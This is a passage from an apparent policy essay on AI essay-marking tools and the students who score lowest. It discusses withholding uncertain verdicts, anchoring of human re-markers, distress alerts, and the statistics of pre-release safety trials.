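The evidence against showing rankings is weaker. Brade and colleagues found no benefit from unfavourable comparisons, and Rogers and Feller found that classmates' excellent essays could discourage students. Neither study compared a marking program that showed a rank with one that did not. It is still reasonable to show a rank only to users who ask for one, since it does not help a weak writer with the next draft.

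But hiding bad news can also harm students. A student whose writing would score 45 and who needs a 70 for a course should find out while there is time to improve or apply elsewhere, as students in Mexico City did from their mock exam. Software can leave out the comparison with classmates and still state plainly that the essay would not meet the requirement. If it withholds that too, it may only postpone the disappointment until the student can do nothing about it.

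### Withholding uncertain verdicts

A marking program can give comments without a verdict when it cannot reliably predict whether the work would pass. Suppose the pass mark is 40, the program gives an essay 38, and its marks typically differ from a careful human mark by 8 points (one standard deviation). If the errors are normally distributed around zero, there is a 40 percent chance that the essay deserves to pass.

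To keep the chance of a wrong "fail" below 5 percent, the program could fail an essay only if it gave a mark of 27 or lower. By the same rule, it could pass an essay only if it gave a mark of at least 53. If the program's marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, about 24 percent of essays fall between these limits and need a human decision. Hardly any fall below 27, so people would decide almost every fail.

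The calculation is too optimistic for language models, because the ones Corsi and colleagues tested marked weak essays too generously. An essay with an apparently safe 55 could therefore be a fail. A developer would have to measure the errors on weak essays separately, because a figure for all essays would hide this bias.

Texas already sends answers to human scorers when its scoring engine's confidence in a mark is low. It does this to improve accuracy, so the practice is not evidence that withholding a mark spares pupils distress. Waiting can also be distressing, as the Indian exam disputes suggest. The program should therefore tell the user when a person will decide, and someone has to make sure that person decides on time.

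### Human re-marking

Having a teacher review an AI's mark is of little use if the teacher defers to it. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment where 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers were less likely to correct the AI than the colleague, and the remaining error was 22 percent larger. When it was too generous, they corrected both equally readily. Students marked too harshly by an AI, who most need a correction, would therefore be less likely to get one than if a teacher had marked them.

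The reviewer should mark the work without seeing the software's mark, to avoid being anchored by it. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, notes in a working paper quoted by Wonkhe that parallel marking prevents this anchoring, but that a full human review of every answer leaves no gain in efficiency. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. That rule protects pupils in official exams but does not cover people using practice tools.

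Human review can also affect a student's right to complain. The body that handles university complaints in England and Wales cannot overrule academic judgement, but it can ask whether an expert made one. Wonkhe argues that universities could lose their protection against appeals if software effectively decides the marks. That would help students with wrong marks if they complained in time. In India, the reviews came too late to secure some university places.

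Reviewers have limited time. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that a lecturer who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. Re-marking only the ten weakest essays would mean reading 15,000 words. If a program marks 12,000 essays and sends a quarter of them to people, reviewing those at ten minutes each takes 500 hours.

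AI help may not reduce the workload either. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested AI-drafted comments on a university machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants saw drafts for a random selection of answers. They were about 11 percentage points more likely to give feedback when they had a draft, but spent about 10.6 seconds longer on it on average. A British trial of AI marking likewise found that keeping people in charge was complex and might save no time in the long run, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026).

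An overloaded reviewer will either take too long or approve the software's mark without much thought. Reviewing every fail and every challenged mark, plus a small random sample of the rest, would use the available hours better than a quick look at everything. The random sample helps find marks that are too high, which students rarely challenge. A supplier with too few reviewers for the number of fails it expects could offer comments without verdicts.

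### Distress alerts and referral

A program that detects distress has to alert somebody who can help, and most of its alerts may be false. Suppose 20 of a school's 1,000 pupils are seriously distressed in a given month. Software that detects 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones. If each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, the safeguarding lead would need about 22 hours a month. After weeks in which three out of four alerts are false, the safeguarding lead may start to skim them and miss a pupil in danger.

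These accuracy figures are invented. The mental health section of the English standards sets no minimum accuracy, so a supplier could comply with software that misses most distressed pupils or raises more false alarms than staff can handle. A buyer should ask for both error rates, measured on pupils of the same age as those who will use the software. Figures from adults who write long messages to a chatbot may not apply to 12-year-olds who write two words under an essay.

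A supplier can test the route to help by sending warning messages from test accounts at different times, including at night and during holidays, and recording how long a trained person takes to respond. Even if 50 test messages all get through, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, so the tests need to continue after release. For adults and home users, the supplier would have to pay for its own staff or arrange for another service to take referrals. A link to a helpline is cheaper, but nobody will notice if the user does not call.

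The evidence that referral helps is indirect. Support from a counsellor made the largest difference in research on career guidance, and the American trials that combined early warnings with help for pupils found small benefits. Neither tested a distress alert after a low automated score. Researchers could test this by giving some users a call from a trained person and others a link to the same service, then comparing their distress a month later. Any user in immediate danger would have to get the call.

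Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. A pupil may write about a family problem in an essay without wanting the school to know, and pupils who learn that software reports such passages may stop writing honestly. Under the English standards, suppliers should store as little of this information as possible and limit access to authorised staff. Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives extra protection to information about health, which a distress flag may well reveal. The risk is greater at work, because the person who reads the alert may also decide on promotions. An employer could reduce this risk by sending alerts to an outside health service instead of a manager.

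### A release test for the lowest fifth

None of these measures guarantees that a product is safe for people who score low, so a developer should test the finished product with these people before releasing it widely. For example, the developer of a program that scores and comments on practice essays could first ask 12,000 students to write an essay for teachers to mark. The 2,400 students with the lowest marks would enter the trial. The developer would randomly assign half of them to use the program for a term, while the other half would write the same essays and receive their feedback after the trial.

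The developer has to choose the lowest fifth before anyone uses the program, because comparing the program's lowest scorers with its other users would mostly show that struggling students differ from successful ones.

The trial measures self-efficacy on a scale from 0 to 4 and takes quitting from enrolment records. For distress, it counts how many students score at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a common threshold for moderate depression. Students under 18 would need a version for adolescents. Before the trial begins, the developer publishes the largest increase in harm that it would accept for each outcome. The program passes only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval stays within that limit. These results are invented:

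| Outcome after one term | Control | Program | Difference (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-efficacy | 2.40 | 2.33 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | −0.14 |
| Quit the course | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 points (−0.8 to +2.8) | +3 points |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 10.0% | 13.0% | +3.0 points (+0.5 to +5.5) | +4 points |

The program passes the tests for self-efficacy and quitting but fails the one for distress, because the true increase in distress could be as large as 5.5 points. The developer would have to change the program and test it again.

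Passing a program merely because a difference was not statistically significant would be a mistake. With only 100 students per group, the same rates of quitting would be compatible with a true difference anywhere from 5 percentage points less quitting to 7 points more, so a small trial could make almost any program look safe. However, a strict test would fail about one in six harmless programs on at least one outcome by chance, if the three results were independent.

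The limits are value judgements. If 100,000 low scorers later used this program, an increase of 2.8 percentage points would mean 2,800 more people quitting, and the program would still have passed that part of the test. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the limits, ideally with advice from students who have failed courses.

The trial also needs rules for stopping early. Any student who reports thoughts of self-harm should hear from a trained person the same day, whichever group they are in, and the program should stop showing scores to that student. If a student attempts suicide, the whole trial should pause until an independent committee has examined whether the program could have contributed.

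Halfway through recruitment, the committee compares how many students have quit among the first 600 in each group to complete the term. It stops the trial if the program's group has more quitters than the control group by over 2.18 standard errors. For example, if 30 have quit in the control group, the committee stops the trial if at least 49 have quit in the program's group. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, but using it at two separate checks would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 8 percent.

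Missing answers can hide harm, because discouraged students are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire. If 20 percent of the students using the program don't answer, compared with 10 percent of the control group, that difference is a warning sign. The developer should contact the students who didn't answer before drawing any conclusion about distress.

Language models change often, and the English standards call for testing new versions before release. Developers can't repeat a term-long trial for every update, but they could reserve it for changes to how the program scores work or phrases its feedback on low results, and use quicker checks on sample essays for other updates.

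### How many people a test needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how small an increase the researchers want to detect. For two proportions, *p*₁ in the control group and *p*₂ in the group that uses the program, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, so it would detect a real increase of this size four times out of five.

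For an increase in quitting from 5 to 8 percent, the formula gives about 1,050 people per group, slightly fewer than the trial above has. Diagnosed depression and anxiety need far more. Among Swedish girls, an extra year of grades raised diagnoses from 1.41 to 1.98 percent. With these proportions, the term in square brackets is 0.0333 and the squared difference is 0.0000325:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0333 / 0.0000325 ≈ 8,000

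The trial would need about 16,000 low scorers in total. If they made up the lowest fifth of users, the developer would have to start with about 80,000 people. Few suppliers of school software could manage that, although a state exam board or the maker of a popular chatbot could.

The required sample grows again if researchers assign whole schools to the program instead of individual pupils, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. Researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of participants per school and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With 100 low scorers per school and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so each group would need about 16,000 pupils at 160 schools.

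No test before release could be large enough to detect an increase in suicide. To detect a doubling from 20 to 40 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow about 118,000 people in each group for a year. They would have to look for this harm after release. If a state randomly chose some districts to start using marking software a year before the others, researchers could compare hospital and death records between the two groups during that year.
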